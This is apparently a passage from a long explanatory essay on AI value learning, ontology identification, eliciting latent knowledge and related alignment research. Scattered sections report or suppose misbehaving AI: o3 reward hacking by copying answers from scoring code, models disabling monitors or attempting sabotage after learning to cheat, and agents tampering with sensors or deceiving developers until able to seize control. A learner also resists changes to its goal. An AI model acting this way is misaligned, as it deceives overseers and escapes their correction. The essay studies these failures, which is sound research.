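Developers need to be able to correct an AI system mainly because they expect to give it the wrong goal at first. The agenda's part on value specification is about getting the goal right. Soares and Fallenstein think it implausible that anyone could write out their intentions in a form a machine can read, even for simple tasks, because intentions are vague and depend on context. Nobody can write a rule for recognizing cats in pictures either, but programmers can train a system to do it. The value learning problem is how to build a system that learns what its operators want and acts on it.

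Value specification can involve a utility function in two ways. The system's target may be a function that scores outcomes, and the system may learn about people by assuming that they maximize something. Neither assumption requires the other. A sales forecasting program can model shoppers as utility maximizers without being one, and a medical system could maximize a score for patients' health while assuming that the patients act out of habit.

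### Classifying outcomes

In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a system that has learned how the world works and can predict the outcome of each available action. The system rates these outcomes and takes the action whose outcome is rated highest. Its operators adjust the ratings by giving it labelled examples. The ratings amount to an explicit utility function that the system learns instead of receiving from a programmer.

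Soares uses a proposal that Bill Hibbard made in 2001 to explain why a simple function won't do. Hibbard suggested training a recognizer to detect happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building a more intelligent system to produce as much of what it detects as possible. Soares objects that the system would mass-produce animatronic figures that imitate happy people, and Hibbard later accepted that the proposal was flawed. Suppose making a person happy takes 1,000 units of resources and making a smiling figure takes 1 unit. With a million units, the system can make a thousand people happy or build a million figures, so a function that counts smiles favours the figures. If the programmers forbid figures, the system looks for the method that takes the next fewest resources, such as drugging people.

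A utility function that counts smiles leaves out the size and moral worth of whatever is smiling, so the system sets these to whatever values raise the count. This worry depends on maximization, or at least on a powerful search for high scores. A system that copied what good carers do might also mistake smiling figures for people, but copying carers would not lead it to fill the world with such figures.

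### What the training data leave open

Learning the function from examples doesn't remove the problem. If the operators label many scenes of happy people as good and many of suffering people as bad, the labels fit both "happy people are good" and "human-shaped things that look happy are good". Soares compares this to an old parable about a program trained to spot tanks hidden among trees. It did very well on held-back photographs but badly on new ones. It had learned to detect brightness, because the original photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without tanks on a sunny day.

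Ambiguity identification is the problem of noticing what the data leave open and asking the operators about it. A system can't ask about everything. Soares imagines one that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, and doesn't ask whether brains matter until long after the programmers have lost interest. Arbital compares the problem to standard methods in which a learner finds the boundary of a concept with as few questions as possible, but says it is probably different. In the standard methods, the designer usually supplies the features that might matter, whereas nobody in the tank story had thought of brightness. When MIRI turned to machine learning, Taylor et al. (2016) put the problem first among eight research topics.

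Neither the statement nor the basic worry involves a utility function. The tank detector has no preferences about tanks, and any system that learns from examples can fail the same way. A utility function changes how much damage an unnoticed ambiguity does and whether the system will accept further training. Soares warns that a learner that currently rates the animatronic figures highly has the usual incentive to keep its goal, and may remove the part of itself that learns. Armstrong (2015) says in *Motivated Value Selection* that designers can fully solve this problem if the agent has a probability distribution over utility functions, but that this requirement may be too restrictive.

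### Modelling the operator

A system that knew a lot about people could probably work out for itself that they care more about brains than about breezes. Operator modelling is the problem of extracting someone's preferences from a model of that person. The agenda starts from inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. This method looks for rewards that would explain a person's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given the rewards and finds behaviour that earns them.

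The usual version allows for mistakes by assuming that people choose better options more often. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the rule as

$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(k\, E[U(c)]\big),$$

where $E[U(c)]$ is the expected utility of choice $c$ and $k$ measures how rational the person is. At $k = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $k$ grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. This works if mistakes are random. But if a chess player falls into the same trap in every game, the rule suggests that they like the trap.

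Soares raises two other difficulties. The first arises if preferences are taken to be about what the operator observes. Suppose an operator asks a system to take a friend into hiding. The system could instead abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that the friend is safe, and spend the savings on improving the operator's life. That plan may score higher than hiding the friend, although most operators would be horrified to learn of it. The second difficulty is that a system that scores itself by how well it satisfies its operator gains from making the operator easier to satisfy. Forbidding all influence on the operator isn't an option, because even asking a question influences the person who answers it.

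Manipulation of this kind doesn't require the system to have a utility function. If developers train a chatbot on its users' ratings, training strengthens whatever behavior raises the ratings, including flattery and persuading users to want what the chatbot can easily provide. This can happen without the chatbot planning it.

### Separating values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer with perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour could learn about that person's preferences. For example, if Ann says she is on a diet but eats a biscuit every evening, at least four accounts fit her behaviour.

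| What Ann wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| To eat biscuits | She does what she most wants |
| To lose weight | She gives in to temptation |
| To avoid biscuits | She does what she least wants |
| Nothing in particular | She eats a biscuit every evening, whatever she wants |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the second column a planner, $p$, which turns a reward function $R$ into a policy. An observer who knows Ann's policy $\pi$ can accept any pair for which

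$$p(R) = \pi.$$

There is such a pair for every reward function, because one possible planner ignores $R$ and always outputs $\pi$. So Ann's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. Watching her in more situations doesn't help, since the observer is already assumed to know what she would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest account would favor unrealistic ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. With a few more lines, such a program can also compute Ann's policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The last account in the table comes close to this minimum because it needs only the policy and an instruction to ignore the reward. So does an account in which Ann gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she does and 0 for anything else, much like the utility function that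 fits a robot spinning until its battery dies. A realistic account must also describe her tastes and weaknesses, which they argue makes it longer.

An observer can also explain the same behavior by reversing both what a person wants and how they act on it. Someone who perfectly pursues biscuits behaves exactly like someone who wants to avoid biscuits and always does what they least want, and the programs describing these two people are about equally long. Preferring the simpler account therefore can't even rule out that people want the opposite of what they seem to want. The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language to make any chosen account short, but this seems a minor assumption.

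More computing power won't help either. *What is ambitious value learning?* treats value learning as the problem of defining the behaviour we want, with infinite computing power if necessary, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies even then. They conclude that the designer has to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Asking Ann what she wants is a good idea, but her answer is more behaviour, so the observer still has to assume that she usually knows and says what she wants.

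The theorem is about reward functions, but the difficulty remains even if Ann doesn't have one and has only a loose collection of aims that she never weighs against each other. An observer still has to decide which of her actions express those aims and which are lapses.

### When the operators don't know

People are sometimes unsure what they ought to want. The agenda lists this as a philosophical problem called normative uncertainty. It mentions a suggestion by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the system work out what its operators would conclude if they had more information and more time to think.

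Soares worries that if a powerful system searches for the moral arguments that people find most convincing, it may find some that work by causing a psychotic breakdown or a religious conversion. The operators can't easily filter these out, because someone who has just heard an invalid but extremely persuasive argument will label it valid.

We can ask how to act when unsure about right and wrong without mentioning utility, but one obvious method of answering is to average the utilities that different moral theories assign to an action. Say a system gives 60% probability to a theory on which an action gains 1 point and 40% to a theory on which it loses 2. The average is $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$, so the system refuses. If we halve every number in the second theory, that theory still recommends the same actions, but the average is now $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ and the system goes ahead. Soares says that early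 models of agents unsure which utility function is the true one strongly resemble problems of combining votes.

### Reward models

Developers of language models have taken a more modest approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They start with a model trained on text and ask people to compare pairs of its responses. They train a second network, the reward model, to predict these comparisons, and then adjust the first model so that its responses score higher. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe this as learning what to achieve separately from how to achieve it. They assume that a network can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it.

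If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two responses, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A is

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

This is the rule from inverse reinforcement learning with two options and $k = 1$. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Like the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, the scores can't represent preferences that form a cycle.

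So the assumption that people maximize something, with some noise, is still there, and it can hide real disagreement. Suppose 88% of raters always prefer detailed answers and the other 12% always prefer short ones. The pooled comparisons look like those of a single, slightly erratic person, and the reward model scores detailed answers 2 points higher for everybody.

Leike and colleagues also argue that a suitable reward function must exist. If there are any histories in which the agent behaves acceptably, a function can reward the agent only for those histories. This is correct, but it is very little help in judging whether a network could learn that function from comparisons, because the set of acceptable histories contains everything that was hard to specify.

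### The reward hidden in a policy

A language model trained only to raise its score tends to find strange responses that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability after training. Training tries to maximize the average of

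$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy multiplies each original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

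The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them, leaving a scaled log-ratio of the two policies for each response. For example, suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the starting model gives A 10% of the time and B 90%. If A scores 2 higher than B, the best policy gives A about 45% of the time. The log-ratio is then 1.51 for A and −0.49 for B, and subtracting them gives 2, the original difference in score.

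Rafael Rafailov and colleagues used this in 2023 to train language models without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization, replaces the score in the preference formula with the log-ratio and trains the language model until the formula predicts people's comparisons. Anyone with the trained model and the reference model can then compute a score for any response.

This score is at most a weak as-if utility function for the model. We can calculate a log-ratio for any two language models that give every response some probability, even if the second is the first with random changes, so the existence of the score doesn't show that the model has a goal. The trained model also doesn't behave like a maximizer of the score, since in the example it still gives B, the lower-scoring response, 55% of the time.

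The score also depends only on the text of the prompt and response. Suppose a model tells a user that it has backed up their files. The score is the same whether the backup succeeded or failed, because the text is the same. A utility function over states of the world would give these two outcomes very different numbers. The operator whose friend is in hiding faces the same problem, because the reassuring report reads the same either way. Training on tasks where a program checks the result comes closer to scoring outcomes, since the reward depends on whether the code runs. But the reward reflects only what the program checks, and it is still only a training reward.

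### Written principles and social roles

Developers can also write down what they want in ordinary language. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a language model criticizes and rewrites its own responses using written principles. A model then judges which of two responses fits a principle better, and developers use these judgements to train a preference model. The instruction "cure cancer without doing anything bad" was hopeless as a specification in 2014 because no program could interpret it, but language models now can, at least in ordinary cases.

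The principles needn't assign numbers. "Don't help with fraud" is a prohibition, and an absolute one would violate the continuity axiom. But when developers turn judgements about the principle into a reward, a response that breaks it gets a lower score, and a large enough gain elsewhere can offset this. In this case the utility-like quantity comes from the training method, not from the values people wrote down.

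Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would go further and stop treating preferences as the target. They object to modelling people as maximizers, to expected utility as the standard for rational AI, and to equating alignment with satisfying one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, often on the spot, and that these preferences change with time and context. Some values also can't be measured on a common scale, so a single reward function may fail to capture even one person's values.

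Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to align each system with standards appropriate to its role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A tax adviser, for example, should help clients pay less tax but shouldn't forge receipts, even for a client who would prefer it. We can judge the adviser by this standard without knowing the client's utility function or adding it to anyone else's. They still see a use for reward learning in narrow tasks where people are willing to rate all outcomes on a single scale.

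This removes both uses of the assumption from the statement of the problem, which shows that value specification doesn't need them. The problem remains, because examples of good tax advice, like examples of happy people, don't fully specify what people want. A developer who trains a model on judgements of its advice will also probably end up with a reward again.

### The dispute over GPT-4

By 2023, language models clearly knew a great deal about what people want. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He said they had expected two things to be hard: writing down an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and getting an AI to care about that function. He thought GPT-4 came close to providing such a function, because people can ask it whether an outcome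 is good and usually get a sensible answer. He did not claim that the researchers had expected AI to be incapable of understanding human values.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the system's preferences, and getting it into the system's predictions doesn't accomplish that. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was replying to.

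The agenda contains support for both. Nine years earlier, Soares and Fallenstein had used a contraception analogy to draw the same distinction as Yudkowsky, between understanding the intended goals and pursuing them. But they also present extracting those goals as a separate problem, with ambiguity identification and operator modelling as open technical questions. *The Value Learning Problem* adds that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human is "no easy task".

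On these questions Barnett seems largely right. Current models readily explain that smiling machines can't replace happy people, and they can ask about relevant features, such as brains, without first asking many questions about irrelevant ones, such as the wind. They learned this from human writing, which supplies many of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing from behaviour alone.

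Nate Soares made a different objection, which bears more directly on utility maximization. He argued that answering moral questions as well as a person does is much easier than identifying something that remains good when a superintelligence optimizes for it. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is bad but fools a judge into scoring it higher than any honest plan. If an assistant proposes a single plan at random, the judge is fooled 0.01% of the time. If a system instead searches 100,000 plans and picks the one the same judge scores highest, about ten of them will be bad plans that fool the judge, and the system will almost certainly pick one.

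Whether GPT-4's judgement is good enough depends partly on what developers connect it to. Human-level judgement may be adequate for an assistant that mostly does what it learned from people. It isn't adequate for a maximizer, or for any procedure that generates huge numbers of candidates and keeps the top scorer, even if no component of that procedure is an agent with a utility function. Soares also thought that values needn't be so hard to specify if a system can be directed at people's careful reflection, and that most of the difficulty was in directing a system at any chosen goal.

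Another participant objected that better models make every goal easier to point to, including the wrong ones. The important question is whether training makes the intended goal easier to learn than its rivals, and a model's skill at answering ethical questions isn't enough to show that it does. A year later, Barnett admitted that he had worded the post carelessly. He restated his point, saying that many people around 2015 expected an AI to pursue a formal goal to a literal extreme, whereas language models usually do what the user meant.

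### Knowing and not doing

Language models don't always do what the user meant. Since 2025, some of the clearest examples have come from reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its runs on one set of AI research tasks. In one case, o3 was asked to write a faster program, but it instead found the correct answer already computed by the scoring code and returned that. When METR asked, o3 answered that users didn't want such behaviour.

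Here a system identifies the intended goal but doesn't pursue it, as the agenda warned. This can be explained without a utility function, because training would have strengthened cheating if cheating earned rewards. In Hudson's 2026 tests with coding tasks, giving language models a written description of a goal nearly stopped them from disabling their monitor, but they still cheated about as often. This result is easier to explain if the two behaviors are separately learned habits than if a single goal governs both.

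Other experiments concern what models learn from narrow training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it gave users insecure code without telling them it was insecure. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions, doing so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. This didn't happen when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the code was equally insecure.

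This is the animatronics problem in a real system. The original examples fitted both "write insecure code" and something like "be the kind of assistant that harms its users", and mentioning the class supplied the information needed to distinguish the two. Later in 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar with a model that learned to cheat on real training tasks and went on to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

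In both experiments, people had to guess which ambiguity mattered and resolve it themselves. Soares wanted a system that would find such ambiguities and ask about them. A language model can list many of them if someone shows it the training data, but in ordinary fine-tuning nobody asks it to. The training adjusts the network towards one interpretation without giving the model a chance to ask which one is intended.

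## Ontology identification: finding a goal's terms in a world-model

Even if developers settled every ambiguity in what they want, the system would still have to connect their goal to its world-model. An ontology is the set of things and properties that a goal or a world-model refers to. People state goals in terms of money, diamonds or other people, but a system's world-model may contain none of these. Ontology identification is the problem of finding what in the world-model corresponds to the goal's terms.

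### From sensors to the world

The agenda warns that an agent scored on the rewards it observes will probably take over its own sensors. For example, a robot that earns a point for every diamond its camera sees can hold a photograph of diamonds in front of the lens. Developers could punish such attempts, but Soares and Fallenstein expect that a capable agent would then deceive the developers until it was strong enough to take control anyway.

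They conclude, citing Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015), that the score has to depend on what happens in the world. This creates a new difficulty, because a goal about the world can lose its meaning when the agent changes its mind about what the world contains. Peter de Blanc described this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). A goal about camera pixels avoids it because, as the paper points out, an agent's possible observations stay the same however much it learns.

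### Counting diamonds

The agenda's example is an agent that we rate by how much diamond exists after it acts. Diamond is easier to define than happiness. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms.

Suppose the agent's world-model is a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The model is good if its output matches what the agent observes, even if nothing on the tape is labelled. The tape might hold a list of atoms with the element and position of each. Programmers who could read the list could write a function that finds every carbon atom and checks whether it has four carbon neighbours at the right distance. But another program could make the same predictions by dividing space into tiny cells and recording what fills each one. The function wouldn't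 work on that program, which has no list of atoms. If the agent learned its model from experience, the programmers may not be able to read the tape at all.

Suppose the agent finds that quantum physics predicts its observations better and replaces its model. The diamonds haven't changed, but the new model doesn't contain little balls with definite positions, and it may not refer to atoms at all. Depending on how the programmers wrote the counting function, it might stop with an error, return zero for every possible future, or respond to some pattern that happens to look like the old list. If it always returns zero, the agent has no reason to prefer any action. If it responds to an accidental pattern, the agent will work to produce something nobody asked for. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

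The programmers can't avoid the crisis by stating the goal in terms of the true physics from the start because, as Arbital notes, they may not know what the universe is fundamentally made of.

### De Blanc's translation method

De Blanc proposed a way to carry a utility function from an old model to a new one. Both models have a finite number of states. An action moves the model from one state to another, with certain probabilities, and each state produces observations. The method looks for a map $\phi$, where $\phi(t \mid s)$ is the probability that state $s$ of the new model corresponds to state $t$ of the old one. The utility of a new state is then an average over the old states:

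$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_t \phi(t \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(t).$$

To find $\phi$, a computer also looks for a second map, from the old model to the new one. It adjusts both maps until each model reproduces the other's predictions as closely as possible. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there and translate back, we should get nearly what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should agree about observations.

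De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It first believes the corridor has four cells, then discovers it has five. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The last column below shows the result of applying the same map if the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left.

| Cell in the new model | Corresponding old cell | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the second cell |
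|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the right end, the answer is what most people would expect. But de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method doesn't cover continuous models or agents that get new sensors. Even in the corridor, the search produced different maps from different starting points, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs.

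The method also uses only the structure of the models, not the names of their states. Suppose the old model has one state for "diamond in the vault", and the new model splits it into "diamond" and "perfect fake", which the agent has no test to tell apart. The map sends both to the old state, so both get full utility. People who wanted a diamond would object, but neither model records what they meant.

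### A yes-or-no goal

The agenda formally states the problem as how to identify the ontology of "goals" in a world-model. This problem can arise without numerical utilities. Suppose an agent's only goal is that the vault contains a diamond at midnight. The goal is either met or not, and the agent assigns no value to a second diamond. When atoms disappear from the agent's world-model, it can no longer tell whether the goal is met. An alarm that rings when the diamond is missing has the same problem, although it makes no plans.

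So the statement needs a goal that someone fixed before the world-model existed, or at least separately from it, but that goal doesn't have to be a utility function. The master's thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) also describes the problem in terms of goals, as ensuring that a change in a system's ontology doesn't change what its goals lead it to do. It argues that this is a collection of problems of varying difficulty, many of which involve only a change in the level of detail. The corridor is an easy case of this type, and the move to quantum physics is much harder.

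De Blanc's method relies on numerical utilities. If the goal is the second cell, the middle cell gets a utility of 0.503, so a maximizer will trade a guaranteed place in the middle cell for a 60% chance of reaching the second cell, even if it ends up somewhere worthless otherwise. An agent with a yes-or-no goal has to know whether the middle cell counts. The agent knows which cell it is in, so the 0.503 isn't the probability of any event, and only the meaning of the old goal remains open. The designer could round to the more likely answer, but the corridor is symmetric, so the difference between 50.3% and 49.6% is probably an accident of the search. The map itself works for any goal about the old states, as long as someone adds a rule for borderline cases.

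Borderline cases do more damage when the agent is a maximizer. Suppose the translation counts a certain crystal as half a diamond, and the crystal takes a tenth of the resources to make. An agent that needs one diamond in a vault can choose an undisputed one. A diamond maximizer scores five times as much with the same resources by making the crystal, so it will make no diamonds.

### Goals that form inside the model

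In a learned system, the world-model usually comes before the goal. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022) describes how developers might train an AI to make lots of diamonds without ever defining a diamond. Turner presents this as a plausible story, not a forecast. The AI in the story also kills everyone, which Turner accepts because he is only testing whether developers could direct an AI at diamonds.

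The developers first train a network to predict large amounts of data about the world. It learns a concept of diamond because this helps it predict. The network then learns to imitate people, including some who walk towards diamonds because they want them. Next, the developers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects that aren't diamonds. The network already represents whether a diamond is nearby, which separates the rewarded cases from the penalized ones. Turner therefore expects training to connect the existing concept to the network's behaviour, roughly as "if a diamond is nearby, approach it". He calls a learned influence like this a shard. The AI would steer towards typical diamonds, and nobody would have to decide how pure a diamond must be.

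Turner expects the concept to survive as the AI gets smarter. Training continues to reward decisions that use it, which should stop stranger concepts from replacing it. Once the AI understands its own training, it has the usual incentive to protect its interest in diamonds. Eventually the AI resolves the conflicts among its shards, which form a utility function. This function uses concepts the AI already has, so nobody needs to translate it.

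Nate Soares replied in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He thinks training centred on diamonds would produce a robot that moves towards diamonds but never learns to think, and that rewarding it for thinking would give it many goals that have nothing to do with diamonds. Any interest in diamonds would probably come with, or give way to, an interest in glittering things, cut stones or being close to diamonds. When the AI reflects on its conflicting motives, small differences in how it resolves the conflicts could decide which motives survive. Soares adds that the original challenge was to learn how to aim an idealized mind at one exact target, not to get a few diamonds.

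Turner answered that extra motives needn't replace the one for diamonds. If the AI mostly chooses plans by whether they lead to diamonds, it will reject a plan to adopt values that would lead to fewer of them. He also thinks MIRI was wrong to choose diamond maximization as a subproblem, because an agent that cares about one simple quantity is unnatural and extremely hard to create. Another commenter suspected that motives tied to planning, such as seeking power, would dominate once the AI began to reflect. *shard theory alignment requires magic* objects that plans like Turner's include steps that nobody yet knows how to carry out.

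Soares's objections are mostly about whether training produces the intended goal and whether that goal survives reflection. They are serious, but Turner still seems right that when a goal forms out of the model's own concepts, there is largely no need to find carbon atoms in a Turing machine.

Ontological crises remain a problem, and Turner lists them among his open questions. An AI might think of itself as a robot with a body and then discover that it runs on many computers in a server farm. If it had learned to value being near diamonds, it is unclear what "near" would now mean. Continued rewards might keep the concept working during training, but they can't help if the AI changes its picture of the world by reasoning after training ends.

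### Is the diamond still in the vault?

The same problem can arise when the system has no goal and people just want an answer from it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical vault that protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for people to operate. A network called the predictor takes camera footage and a sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

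Some of these sequences might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look good. But to predict that a hacked camera will go on showing a diamond, the predictor has to account for the hacking somewhere in its calculations. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the predictor to report such facts.

The obvious approach is to add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. Developers train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer and hope it will also be truthful in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator finds the answer in the predictor's calculations and puts it into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the footage.

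| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like the first two, so both reporters get perfect scores. If the people who label the data make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher, because it reproduces their mistakes. More data of the same kind won't help, and neither will labels for the third case, since people who are fooled would label it "yes".

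Christiano and colleagues call ontology identification a crucial part of this problem. In a person's model, the diamond's location might be a single item with values such as "in the vault" and "in a thief's bag". The predictor might instead record what is at every point in space. Translating between these two models is easy because the reporter can check each point until it finds the diamond. If the predictor uses concepts that people lack, the translation could be long and complicated, and the reporter might more easily learn to imitate a person's reasoning instead.

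This can happen even if the predictor has no goals. Searching over actions makes the consequences worse, because a search that uses a human simulator will favour plans that fool people. But the diamond's owner would have the same question if a person had chosen the actions.

Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that works in every case they can imagine, however unlikely, so their counterexamples show only that a method could fail. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes an entry in its contest for solutions that compared two worlds with identical footage, one with a safe diamond and one with a stolen diamond and a hacked camera. A human simulator gives the same answers in both, so the entry proposed rewarding reporters that are sensitive to the difference. But a reporter could also earn this reward by responding to an irrelevant difference, such as whether the hacker's laptop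 is switched on. The aim in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* is to distinguish cases where the predictor predicts that the diamond will stay from cases where it predicts that tampering will make the diamond appear to stay.

### Concepts that two models must share

How hard a direct translator is to learn depends on how much the network's concepts resemble ours. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions under which one model's concept must be a function of another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as the states of two distant parts of a gas. Each uses a hidden quantity to explain why the observations are related, and the two quantities may differ. Someone who knows either quantity learns nothing more about $X_2$ from seeing $X_1$.

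Alice can be sure that her quantity is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob uses, if and only if she can also work hers out from either observation, $X_1$ or $X_2$, alone. Wentworth and Lorell call such a quantity a natural latent. Temperature is their standard example, because measuring any one part of the gas reveals it. Bob's quantity must account for everything the two parts have in common, including the temperature, so it determines the temperature. The condition is also necessary, because Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his hidden quantity, so each must be enough to determine Alice's.

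The theorem allows for small errors. Let $\epsilon_r$ be the uncertainty that remains about Alice's quantity after seeing only one observation, and $\epsilon_m$ the error in assuming that Bob's quantity explains the whole relationship. The uncertainty about Alice's quantity given Bob's is then at most

$$\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_r.$$

In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Alice's concept is whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch. The second batch nearly always reveals this, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Bob's concept is the coin's bias, which fully explains the relationship between the batches, so $\epsilon_m = 0$. Bob's concept therefore determines Alice's to within about 0.12 bits.

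De Blanc's example of an ontological crisis was an agent that had to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understood as the movement of atoms. The atoms may disappear from its model when it adopts quantum physics. But if the new model makes the same predictions about separate parts of the gas and accounts for how they are related, it has to contain the temperature in some form. It need not contain the position of one particular atom, because that can't be inferred from the rest of the gas. Diamond is probably more like temperature, since a test on either end of a stone shows what the whole stone is made of.

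Alice and Bob only make predictions, so the theorem requires no utility function. It does require them to agree about the observations, and people and the vault's predictor don't agree where it predicts better than they do, which is where it is most useful and most dangerous. Natural latents don't exist for every pair of observations. Where they do, the theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that it is short or that training will find it. Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

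### Reading concepts from trained networks

Experiments on real networks suggest that they share many concepts with people. *Asking without Telling* (2020) searched for categories in two early language networks, BERT and ELMo, without specifying them in advance. Some matched familiar categories, such as whether a name refers to a person. Others were missing from the standard labels. One of these was the difference between large and small numbers, which people can also easily understand.

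More recent work uses probes, the simple formulas Mazeika and colleagues used to predict utilities from a network's internal activity. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether probes could identify the capabilities a query requires. It classified each query along three dimensions (source, transformation and world effect). A probe might succeed by picking up on certain words, so the test included 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, classified the dimension under test correctly 79.09% of the time, compared with about 62% for three text-only methods. They got all three dimensions right for 60.45% of the queries, compared with 36% to 39% for the text-only methods.

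The network's activity therefore contains information about these categories that the text-only methods missed. But the probes got at least one dimension wrong for about 40% of the queries, which would be far too unreliable for guarding a diamond. They also learned from labeled examples, as ARC's reporter does, so their accuracy can't show whether a similar probe would report the truth when people are wrong.

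Testing that requires a model whose answers differ from what it has learned. One test in *MechELK* (2026) uses 1,200 factual questions and models that researchers trained to answer them incorrectly while retaining the correct answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses censored Chinese models, which nobody built for such an experiment. It trains probes on a model's internal activations under instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tests the probes on other questions. These tests resemble the vault case much more closely than ordinary classification does. But they depend on researchers knowing the right answers, and in ARC's hardest case only the predictor has the information.

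## Naturalized induction: learning about a world that contains the learner

The predictor in ARC's thought experiment watches a vault from the outside, but a real predictor runs on a computer that is part of the world it predicts. The computer gives off heat, and it stops working if somebody drops an anvil on it. Soares and Fallenstein call the problem of learning under these conditions naturalized induction. They ask which environments could contain a given agent, how likely each one is before the agent has seen anything, and how to score the agent. All three questions have good answers for a learner outside the world, so the agenda starts with that case.

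### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor for a world that sends it one bit at a time. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that print bits. A program $n$ bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-n}$, so every extra bit halves the weight and simple explanations count for more. When a bit arrives, the predictor discards every program that printed something else. Its probability that the next bit is 1 is the share of the remaining weight held by programs that print 1 next.

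Suppose there were only four programs, with made-up lengths, and the world sends 1, 1, 1.

| What the program prints | Length | Starting weight | Share after 1, 1 | Share after 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 forever | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 forever | 3 bits | 1/8 | 76% | 94% |
| 1, 1, 0, over and over | 5 bits | 1/32 | 19% | 0% |
| 1, 1, 1, then 0 forever | 7 bits | 1/128 | 5% | 6% |

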